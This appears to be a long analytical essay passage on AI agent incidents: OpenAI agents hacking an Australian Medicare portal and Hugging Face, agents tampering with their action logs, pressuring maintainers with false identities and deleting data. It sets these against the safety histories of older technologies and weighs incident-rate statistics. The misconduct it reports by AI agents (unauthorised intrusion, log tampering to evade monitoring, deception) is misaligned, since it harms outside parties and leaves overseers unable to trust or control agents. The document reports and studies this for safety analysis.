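The Medicare case is the best documented of the slow ones, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from them. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June (18 June in UTC), it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both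 public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. The company told no one in Australia for another 29 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised this delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a later inquiry, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

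The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for about 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, a security official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Much of this fits Ogburn's account. The agency had a procedure for tips about security flaws, but apparently none for quickly alerting the people who needed to know about a break-in by an AI company's agent.

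### Missing precautions or an unsolved problem

People disagree about why OpenAI's agents got as far as they did. Many security practitioners think OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) highlights gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. If this view is right, safeguards are delayed mostly by the time companies take to adopt measures that already exist.

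Many AI safety researchers see a deeper failure of *alignment*, meaning that the models pursued something their developers did not want. They expect this to become harder to prevent as agents learn to reason covertly. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator who worked on METR's report calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. If these researchers are right, there is no complete solution for companies to adopt.

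OpenAI's evidence largely supports the practitioners. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT, which customers already had. Applied crudely to the 700 agents in the July attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, although they would have had far less help from one another.

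The agents' written reasoning gives some support to the safety researchers' view. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had altered small parts of the record of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. If future agents could alter those logs, monitoring, the main safeguard OpenAI added after July, would become much weaker.

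Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of each view. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they reject the idea that 30-year-old security methods are enough, because those methods may not contain more capable agents. They want more research on *control*, which means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring what it does, whatever its goals. They also want tools that make existing methods easier to apply, and organisational standards that make companies use them. They expect extra money to achieve more in these areas than in alignment research.

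They also find the incidents somewhat reassuring because, in their view, the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That fits the Hugging Face attack, which the victim detected within days. The Medicare breach fits less well, since it went unnoticed for weeks, though perhaps because nobody was looking rather than because the agent hid anything.

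The middle position seems right for July 2026. OpenAI had a working monitoring method but did not apply it, and its staff saw the message board two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. Neither mistake came from an unsolved problem. However, one successful repair can't show whether the same precautions would contain a much more capable model.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could shorten the delay by making companies report failures sooner, but as of December 2026 few cover these cases. In Australia, a briefing for the responsible minister described the Medicare breach as having no regulatory implications. The government is considering an AI safety law for 2027.

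Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to EU regulators without undue delay. The Act defines "serious" by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in to a statistics portal might not qualify. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

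In the United States, the duties vary by state. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk. An Illinois law that took effect the same month requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, so it can cover a deployed recruitment agent but not a developer's failed test. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary.

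New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had made that determination on 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

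## How safety developed after earlier technologies arrived

The internet's first large security failure came on the night of 2 November 1988, when an attack slowed computers at American universities and research laboratories until people could no longer use them. The US government set up a permanent team for such emergencies before the end of the month. Software makers took about fifteen years longer to ship products that could resist the same kind of attack by default.

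### The Morris worm

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a research network that the US Defense Department began funding in the late 1960s. In 1981 it connected just over 200 computers, and most of its users were researchers who had little reason to fear one another. Its software therefore let an administrator mark another computer as "trusted", so that people logged in there could enter without a password. When a password was required, the network usually sent it as readable text. These features were convenient in a small community, and they were still in use when the network had grown to about 60,000 computers.

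Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It got in through flaws in two common programs, through trusted connections and by guessing weak passwords. Morris doesn't seem to have wanted to damage anything. The worm checked whether it had already infected a computer, but one time in seven it made another copy anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking an infection. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up on each machine until it had no capacity left for anything else. Morris released the worm on purpose, but most of the harm came from his design mistake, so the case was partly misuse and partly an accident.

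Many accounts say the 1988 Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham says he was there when people came up with this figure, and recalls that someone guessed the size of the network and then guessed that the worm had infected a tenth of it. *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (Howard, 1997) cites later research that found 2,100 to 2,600 infected computers. If the internet had 60,000 computers, as the earlier figures imply, that would be about 4% of them. The worm still disrupted the whole network for several days, because many sites disconnected themselves to avoid infection.

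Experts at MIT, Berkeley, Purdue and elsewhere analysed the worm and circulated fixes. DARPA, the defence research agency that sponsored the internet, decided that the response to the next emergency shouldn't depend on volunteers finding each other. By the end of November it had founded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, the first organisation of its kind. CERT/CC answered calls from sites under attack, put them in touch with experts and other victims, and collected reports of software flaws. It generally published a warning about a flaw only once a fix existed. It kept the names of affected sites secret because it expected fewer reports if victims feared publicity.

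CERT/CC had no power to enforce its advice. In 1996 its manager, Richard Pethia, told a US Senate subcommittee that intruders were getting in through default passwords, easily guessed passwords and widely known flaws, as they had in 1988. He saw no evidence that most products were becoming more secure. He said software companies concentrated on getting products to market quickly and would probably continue until customers demanded safer ones.

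### What the records showed

In 1994, Howard asked CERT/CC's staff how serious the internet's security problems were. They wanted to know too, but they couldn't tell him because they had handled emergencies one at a time for more than five years and nobody had added them up.

Howard did this for his doctoral thesis. For the early years he had only an archive of more than 10,000 emails and other messages, which he read in order and sorted into incidents. For May 1992 onward he could use summaries written by CERT/CC's staff, but several summaries often described the same incident, so he searched for matching names and methods and merged the duplicates. He ended up with 4,567 reports from late 1988 to 1995, of which 268 were false alarms and 4,299 were incidents.

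His definition of an incident differs from the one used for AI agents. He counted any group of related attacks, even if they failed or caused no harm. In 38% of the incidents, intruders failed to get in. In 24% they got into an ordinary account, and in 28% they gained "root" access, meaning full control of at least one computer. Most of the rest involved people misusing access they already had, for example to exchange pirated software. Very few attacks destroyed anything.

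In a simple count of incidents, a failed login on one afternoon counts the same as a campaign against hundreds of organisations. The largest incident in the records involved more than 1,500 sites, and the longest lasted nearly two years. Howard therefore also calculated "sites per day". An incident that involved ten sites over five days adds two sites to each of those days. The total for each day is a rough measure of activity.

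By this measure, activity grew about 7% more slowly than the number of connected computers. Root break-ins grew about 19% more slowly and failed attempts about 17%. The trend in sites per day was statistically significant but weak, explaining less than a tenth of the variation from one quarter to the next.

Denial-of-service attacks, which make a computer or network unusable, were the main exception. They grew about 50% a year faster than the number of computers. Howard counted only 143 incidents involving them, about 3% of the total, but in February 2000 attacks of this type knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline for hours.

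The thesis also compares break-ins with the number of internet domains (named groups of computers, such as those under cmu.edu) and reports the opposite result, that root break-ins grew about 36% faster than domains. This is hard to reconcile with Howard's yearly totals, which work out at about 315 incidents per 10,000 domains in 1990, 278 in 1994 and 106 in 1995. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998), a summary of the thesis, omits the comparison with domains. The result for computers is more reliable.

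### Estimating what nobody reported

Most attacks were never reported to CERT/CC. Howard's best evidence came from two US military agencies that had studied how often people reported attacks on military computers. The Defense Information Systems Agency found that people reported about one attack in 140, and the Air Force Information Warfare Center found that they reported about one in eight.

An incident usually contains many attacks, though, and one report is enough to reveal it. If people report each attack with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that someone reports an incident of *a* attacks is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵃ. With *r* at 0.7% and ten attacks per incident, this is about 6.8%. CERT/CC's records contain 1,168 real incidents for 1995, so the true number would be roughly 1,168 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 17,200. With a thousand attacks per incident, people would report nearly every incident,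 and the true number would be close to 1,168.

Howard also used the records of one organisation, which he calls Site A, that reported every incident it noticed. Scaling up from those records gave 16,800 to 22,800 incidents in 1995, so his estimates for that year run from about 1,200 to 22,800, a nineteenfold range. He was more confident about the worst cases. CERT/CC probably missed at most 4% of the long root break-ins that affected dozens of sites, because each one created so many chances for a report.

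These are rough estimates, but much worse ones circulated. One author multiplied about one attack a day by 2.5 million connected computers to get roughly 900 million attacks a year. Howard pointed out that the daily figure came from whole sites, not single computers. Multiplying it by the 120,000 domains that existed in July 1995 gives 44 million attacks a year, about a twentieth as many. Even that is probably too high, because the sites behind the daily figure were well known and attracted more intruders than most.

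### Incidents per 10,000 computers

The two sets of counts make it possible to calculate an incident rate, which is still impossible for most AI agents. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* gives the number of incidents reported each year, and Howard's thesis gives the estimated number of connected computers each July. In 1990, for example, CERT/CC counted 252 incidents among 276,400 computers:

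252 ÷ 276,400 × 10,000 ≈ 9.1 incidents per 10,000 computers.

The table repeats the calculation for other years and for Howard's own totals, which include the false alarms.

| Year | Connected computers | CERT/CC's count | Per 10,000 | Howard's count | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 130,000 | 132 | 10.2 | 59 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 276,400 | 252 | 9.1 | 258 | 9.3 |
| 1992 | 1,067,588 | 773 | 7.2 | 524 | 4.9 |
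| 1994 | 3,225,177 | 2,341 | 7.3 | 1,280 | 4.0 |
| 1995 | 6,641,541 | 2,412 | 3.6 | 1,277 | 1.9 |

Between 1990 and 1995, the rate fell by 60% on CERT/CC's count and by almost 80% on Howard's, while the number of incidents rose several times over. The two counts differ mainly because Howard merged reports of the same incident. His figure for 1989 may be low because few people had heard of CERT/CC yet.

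The fall is suspicious because much of it happened in a single year. By CERT/CC's count, the rate hardly changed between 1992 and 1994, then halved in 1995. CERT/CC gave three reasons why its count had almost stopped growing, none of which made computers safer. Many sites now reported to other response teams, some handled repeat incidents without telling anyone, and CERT/CC's own staff had got better at recognising when separate reports belonged together. If the share of incidents that reached CERT/CC halved in 1995, that alone would explain the drop.

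The earlier decline in Howard's count, from 9.3 in 1990 to 4.0 in 1994, is better evidence of progress because he merged reports in the same way throughout. But the addition of thousands of computers that nobody wanted to attack may also have lowered the rate, without protecting anyone already at risk. Intruders preferred certain targets, and Site A alone was involved in nearly a tenth of all incidents.

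The decline also didn't last. CERT/CC counted 3,734 incidents in 1998 and 52,658 in 2001. Surveys found about 37 million connected computers in July 1998 and 126 million in July 2001, so the rate rose from 1.0 to 4.2 incidents per 10,000 computers. The surveyors had changed their method since 1995, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, but the rise after 1998 is too steep for that to matter much. Datamation's *Steep Rise in Net Viruses Software Security Flaws* reports that a CERT/CC staff member attributed the 2001 increase to greater awareness of what counts as an incident. That may be partly right, but unusually destructive worms also spread that year.

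CERT/CC stopped publishing incident figures after 2003, when it counted 137,529 incidents. By then automated attacks had become so common that CERT/CC thought the number of reports was a poor measure of the attacks' scope or impact.

### Code Red

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. It infected about 359,000 computers on 19 July, at least 138 times as many as the Morris worm had. It replaced websites with a message from the supposed attackers and tried to overload the White House's web address with traffic. A second worm used the same flaw and left infected computers open to later intruders.

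Code Red infected about 0.3% of the computers on the internet, compared with roughly 4% in 1988. But the cost of cleaning up depends on the number of infected machines, not their share of the network, and people now used those machines for business as well as research. The rate of incidents per computer had fallen, but that rate doesn't measure how large each incident is. The network had grown so much that a single flaw in a popular product could expose hundreds of thousands of owners at once.

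Code Red exploited a buffer overflow, as the Morris worm had thirteen years earlier. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has room for and can run the excess as instructions. Microsoft had released a fix on 18 June, a month before Code Red's peak, but each owner had to hear about it and install it. Many didn't know they were running a web server, because some versions of Windows had switched it on during installation.

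Pethia had expected software makers to change when their customers insisted, and they more or less did. In September 2001, after another worm, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company soon paused work on Windows for about two months to train developers and look for flaws. The next version of Windows for servers, released in 2003, did not install the web server by default.

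Worms continued to spread in the meantime. In January 2003, one called Slammer infected roughly 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Microsoft then moved to a monthly schedule for security fixes, and in August 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that turned on the firewall, which blocks unwanted connections. Windows XP had included the firewall since 2001, but it was off by default.

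### Steam boilers

Steamboats spread along American rivers after 1810. Their high-pressure boilers were light and cheap, but prone to exploding. In 1816 the boiler of the *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River and killed about a dozen people. The US Patent Office later estimated that more than 2,500 people had died in over 230 steamboat explosions by 1848. Nobody kept good records of how many hours the boilers ran, so the death rate per hour of use is unknown.

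Congress first required steamboat inspections in 1838, after a series of disasters. The law set no clear standard for the boilers or for the inspectors' qualifications, and explosions continued. Congress could have written a better law, because the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had already used government money to study the causes of explosions and had proposed detailed rules. A stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests, limited working pressure and made engineers obtain licences.

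Even then, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in April 1865 and killed well over 1,000 people, many of them soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The boat was carrying about 2,000 passengers, several times its legal limit. The law also applied only to steamboats, and most states did little about similar boilers in factories until an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules two years later, and American mechanical engineers completed a model code for the rest of the country in 1914.

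### Motor cars

Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900 and more than 8 million in 1920. The first person known to have died after being hit by one in the United States was Henry Bliss, who stepped off a New York streetcar in 1899. Cars have the best long record of harm per unit of use, because officials have estimated both deaths and miles driven since 1921:

- **1921:** about 13,300 deaths, or 24 per 100 million miles.
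- **1966:** about 50,900 deaths, or 5.5 per 100 million miles.
- **2019:** about 36,400 deaths, or 1.1 per 100 million miles.

Between 1921 and 1966 the rate fell by more than three quarters while the number of deaths nearly quadrupled.

No single safeguard explains the decline. States introduced driving licences, traffic lights and better roads over several decades, and doctors became better at treating injuries. In 1966 Congress first gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars, and from 1968 new cars had to have seat belts. The death rate fell by about 3% a year both before and after the 1966 law, so the law probably doesn't account for all of the later decline. It may still have mattered a great deal, because the rate had been rising slowly in the early 1960s and the earlier decline might not have resumed without it.

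Seat belts also needed a second law, one that required people to wear them. In the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans did. Use rose only after states began to make it compulsory, starting with New York in 1984.

### Knight Capital

Computers took over most of the buying and selling on US stock markets during the 1990s and 2000s. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push share prices down by several per cent within minutes before they recovered. That November the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders before they reached an exchange.

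Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers, was subject to this rule when it updated its trading software in 2012. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than US$460 million.

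The SEC found that Knight had missed several chances to prevent this. Nobody had checked the technician's work. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had no automatic limit to halt trading once losses passed a certain size.

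Knight survived only with emergency funding, and a competitor took it over the following year. The SEC fined it US$12 million. There is no good estimate of how often this kind of failure happens, because firms have little reason to publicise the ones they catch in time or can afford.

The Knight case is the historical case most like an accident with an AI agent. But Knight's program followed fixed instructions, so engineers could later trace exactly why it placed each order.

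### What recurs

In all four cases, somebody had already worked out measures that could have prevented much of the harm, but they were slow to come into general use. The Franklin Institute proposed its boiler rules 16 years before Congress passed an effective law. Code Red's victims could have installed an existing fix, and Knight was already legally required to have controls.

| Technology | Early case | First official response | Later, broader measure | Delay from early case |
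|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | Inspection law, 1838 | Stronger law, 1852 | 36 years |
| Motor cars | 1899 | State and city rules, from the 1900s | Seat belts in all new cars, 1968 | 69 years |
| Internet worms | 1988 | CERT/CC, 1988 | Windows firewall on by default, 2004 | 16 years |
| Automated trading | 2010 | Order controls, 2010 | Unclear | More than 2 years, judging by Knight |

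The delays depend too much on the choice of dates to show a trend, although they look shorter for newer technologies. Ending the count at New York's law on wearing seat belts would add 16 years to the delay for cars. Starting it at the stock market crash of October 1987, in which computerised selling also played a part, would add more than 22 years to the delay for trading.

Measures that relied on each user's effort tended to work slowly, because owners didn't install fixes and drivers didn't wear seat belts. Progress was faster when the safer option was on by default, or when an inspector could stop a boat from sailing. Written rules alone weren't enough, as the Knight case showed.

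Growth in use could also cancel out the safety gains for society as a whole. Annual deaths on US roads peaked in 1972, more than fifty years after the death rate began to fall.

### The bias in choosing cases

Histories of technology and safety often use boilers, cars and the internet as examples, partly because these technologies are still around and are much safer than they once were. This makes it look as if every technology eventually becomes safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 dangerous technologies spread over a century and people made eight of them reasonably safe. A writer who picks four familiar examples from those eight will find that all four became reasonably safe, although only 40% of the 20 did.

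Other technologies had worse safety records. Airlines never made hydrogen airships safe enough, and passengers abandoned them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Leaded petrol poisoned refinery workers in 1924, and doctors warned at the time that it could harm the public. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. For much of that time, drivers became less likely to die in a crash while their cars' exhaust spread lead, so even cars became safer only by some measures.

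The choice of dates can mislead in the same way. Internet security incidents per computer fell by almost 90% from 1990 to 1998, then quadrupled in the next three years. A history that ended in 1998 would leave out that increase, and one that ended with Microsoft's reforms would leave out WannaCry, a worm that infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

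A fairer test would be to list every technology that spread quickly in a given period before looking at how any turned out, then measure how much each was used and how much harm it did over the same number of years. The records for most are probably too poor for this. The four cases can still show how people made a technology safer and how long it took, but not how likely people are to manage it with the next one.

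## Whether serious mistakes are growing faster than use

Howard could divide CERT/CC's incidents by an estimate of the number of computers on the internet. Nobody publishes a similar estimate of how many tasks AI agents perform. People who follow agents' mistakes therefore mostly track whether the number of incidents goes up.

That count is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share reported

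In a hypothetical month, agents perform 10 million tasks and cause 1,000 incidents, or one per 10,000 tasks. People report 50 of the incidents, or 5%. If there are 100 reports the next month, agents may have performed 20 million tasks, the incident rate may have risen to two per 10,000, or people may have reported 10% of incidents. Only a higher incident rate would mean that agents had become more dangerous to use. The rate could even have fallen by a third if the number of tasks had tripled.

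Changes in reporting can also make a technology look safer than it is, as they probably did for the internet in 1995.

### The incidents people post on X

One of the few monthly counts for AI agents comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception, disobedience or shock, and contained an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed the 94.6% that looked irrelevant, leaving 183,420.

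*Scheming* here means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't want. The researchers also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can meet only half of that definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They included incidents that caused no harm, so many are near misses or less serious than that.

Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9:

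- **0 to 2:** the post is irrelevant, describes an ordinary error or offers no evidence.
- **3 or 4:** there is some evidence, but an innocent explanation is still plausible.
- **5:** a transcript or screenshot makes an innocent explanation less likely than a scheming-related one, though the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility.
- **6 or 7:** the evidence is strong, and at 7 it would concern a sceptical expert.
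- **8 or 9:** the behaviour is also severe or clearly strategic.

In total, 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

Nearly three quarters of these (516) scored exactly 5, and only one reached 8. In that case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

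With so many incidents right at the threshold, a slightly stricter scorer could have cut the total by more than half. To test the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and Opus agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a sample of 52 is too small to reveal rare errors, which add up across 183,420 posts. If Opus gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which describes a similar use of language models, warns that the models occasionally invent details and that their ratings tend to cluster.

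An error that stayed constant over time would distort the total number of incidents more than the trend. The number of incidents the researchers found grew 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449.

If those posts track how readily people report misbehaviour, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves about a 2.9-fold increase to be explained by changes in agent use and the incident rate. If agent use rose 2.9-fold, the incident rate did not change. The table shows how the rate would have changed under other assumptions.

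| Assumed growth in agent use | Rate, if reporting did not change | Rate, if reporting rose 1.7 times | Rate, if reporting rose 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | × 3.3 | × 1.9 | × 1.1 |
| 2.9 times | × 1.7 | × 1.0 | × 0.6 |
| 5 times | × 1.0 | × 0.6 | × 0.3 |

A 2.9-fold rise between the first and last months is about 30% a month, which is plausible. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and each user may also have given it more tasks. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted the Meta director's emails, came out only in November 2025, so hardly anyone could have complained about it in the first month.

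The assumption about posts is weaker. Twice as many users would probably write about twice as many posts, even if none of them became readier to complain. The factor of 1.7 would then already include growth in use, and the remaining 2.9 would be a rise in the incident rate. Posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew only by a factor of 1.3, so using them as the comparison would leave a factor of 3.9 to explain. People may also have learned that a screenshot makes a complaint more convincing, and posts with screenshots score higher.

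Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models could each explain the rise, and that they can't separate these explanations because they don't know how many interactions there were. Their data are consistent with the rate per interaction having either doubled or halved.

The study also provides little evidence about serious mistakes, because most of the harm was small or easy to repair. Among the exceptions, Claude Code deleted the live systems that held two and a half years of students' work, and an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about US$270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. The researchers concede that poor understanding may explain such cases better than scheming.

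### The surge of July 2026

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up 93.67% from June, and a total of 1,664 by August. Daily News is an anonymous digest, but OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* also reports more than 300 in July, nearly double June's figure.

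June was an unusually quiet month, though. The percentage rise implies about 158 incidents in June, or 5.3 a day, roughly half the rate in March. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, close to the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes CLTR's own later figure of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, which was a record but only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

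Agent use almost certainly grew by more than 8% between March and August. If people reported the same share of incidents throughout, the incident rate must have fallen. They may well have reported a larger share later on, because the July break-in, which Hugging Face and OpenAI announced during this period, made people more alert to such behaviour. In that case the rate fell even further. But some users may have stopped posting about agents that ignore instructions because this no longer surprised them, and CLTR may have changed its search or scoring. On balance, the later figures are slight evidence against a rising rate, at least for the mostly minor misbehaviour that people post about on X.

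Incident counts depend heavily on their sources. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. That is less than half of what CLTR found in July alone, even though the database covers every kind of AI system. The database relies heavily on news reports, which rarely cover small mistakes such as an agent editing the wrong file. The OECD, which also collects news reports, notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor substitute for an incident rate, because it would fall if news outlets published more articles about other AI topics, such as stock prices, even if agents were no safer.

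Counts for recent months also tend to be too low at first, because some incidents take a long time to come out. A count made in August, for example, would have missed three incidents from May to July. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a case from 18 July, when a Claude model practising tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October. On 28 September, the research lab Transluce reported that agents had apparently tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June.

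### What the catalogues leave out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate events from 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm to somebody.

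This doesn't mean that agents do harm 24% of the time, or even that 24% of their failures do harm. The percentage depends on how the events in the collection came to light. For all 487 records, the breakdown is:

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed by its finder | 199 | 2 |
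| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records in the full collection. If researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, with equally little harm, that share would have dropped to about a quarter even though agents were no safer. The 24% depends just as much on which records are included, since leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40%.

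Kumar and colleagues draw no conclusion about autonomy from the registry, because its records of more and less autonomous agents cover different kinds of events. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that need approval for their actions and in 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. But the first group contains only two records of real-world attacks or failures without an attacker, while the second contains 33. Most of the events in the first group were flaws and demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. Kumar and colleagues instead recommend using the registry to find gaps in safety tests. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker always sets off the failure. An agent could pass all of them and still make a mistake like that of the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database by accident.

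METR's much smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR selected 18 of them from its own tests of agents' capabilities, in which it had found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's share probably reflects the amount the company publishes at least as much as how its models behave, because a developer that published nothing would hardly appear in the catalogue.

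In 25 of the 44 cases the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This reasoning is partly circular, because an agent that did erase its traces would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

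### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, spread across 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, so these were near misses.

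According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One run can produce several actions, and the models may not have had the same number of runs, so these counts don't show how much more dangerous one model is than the other.

If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions is probably between about 4.5% and 14%. To see the most the agents could do, the testers allowed access to the internet, switched off some of the developers' safeguards and set a hacking task. The range therefore doesn't apply to ordinary uses such as booking a hotel, where users do none of these things.

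The figure would be more useful if the institute repeated the test with the same tasks, the same safeguards and a complete record of every run. Exposure and reporting would then stay the same, so any difference would come from the agents or from chance. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way, the Associated Press reports, and a repeat could check that. It would need more than 122 runs, though, because a drop from ten bad runs to five could easily be luck.

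### The evidence that would decide

Five measurements would go a long way towards settling whether serious mistakes are outrunning safeguards.

| Measurement | Supports the concern | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per 10,000 tasks | Rises for the same kind of work | Falls for several quarters in a row |
| Severity | More of the incidents are irreversible or harm outsiders | Average damage per task falls |
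| Repeats of known failures | A failure stays as common per task a year after a fix exists | Each type of failure becomes rare within months |
| Time to detection | Audits find many old incidents that nobody had noticed | Staff had already found most of them within hours |
| Near misses | Near misses and actual harm both rise per task | Safeguards stop more actions while harm falls |

Comparisons of incidents per task have to keep the kind of work fixed, because people give better agents harder tasks. A flat rate would be hard to interpret, because mistakes would still be growing as fast as use, and ten times as many tasks would mean ten times as many people losing their data.

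Helicopter safety offers an example of a usable rate. The US Helicopter Safety Team (USHST, 2026) reports fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, averages them over five years and compares the average with a target. For flights under the general operating rules, the average fell from 0.81 in 2018–2022 to 0.47 in 2021–2025, against a goal of 0.73 for 2025–2029. The rate is usable because people agree on what a fatal accident is, and because averaging keeps one bad month from looking like a trend. There is no similar agreement on which mistakes by AI agents count as serious.

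Damage per task can rise even as the incident rate falls. If incidents per task halved while the average loss per incident tripled, damage per task would rise by 50%. A few huge losses can dominate that average, so it also helps to count incidents above a severity threshold fixed in advance, such as any irreversible loss to a person who never used the agent.

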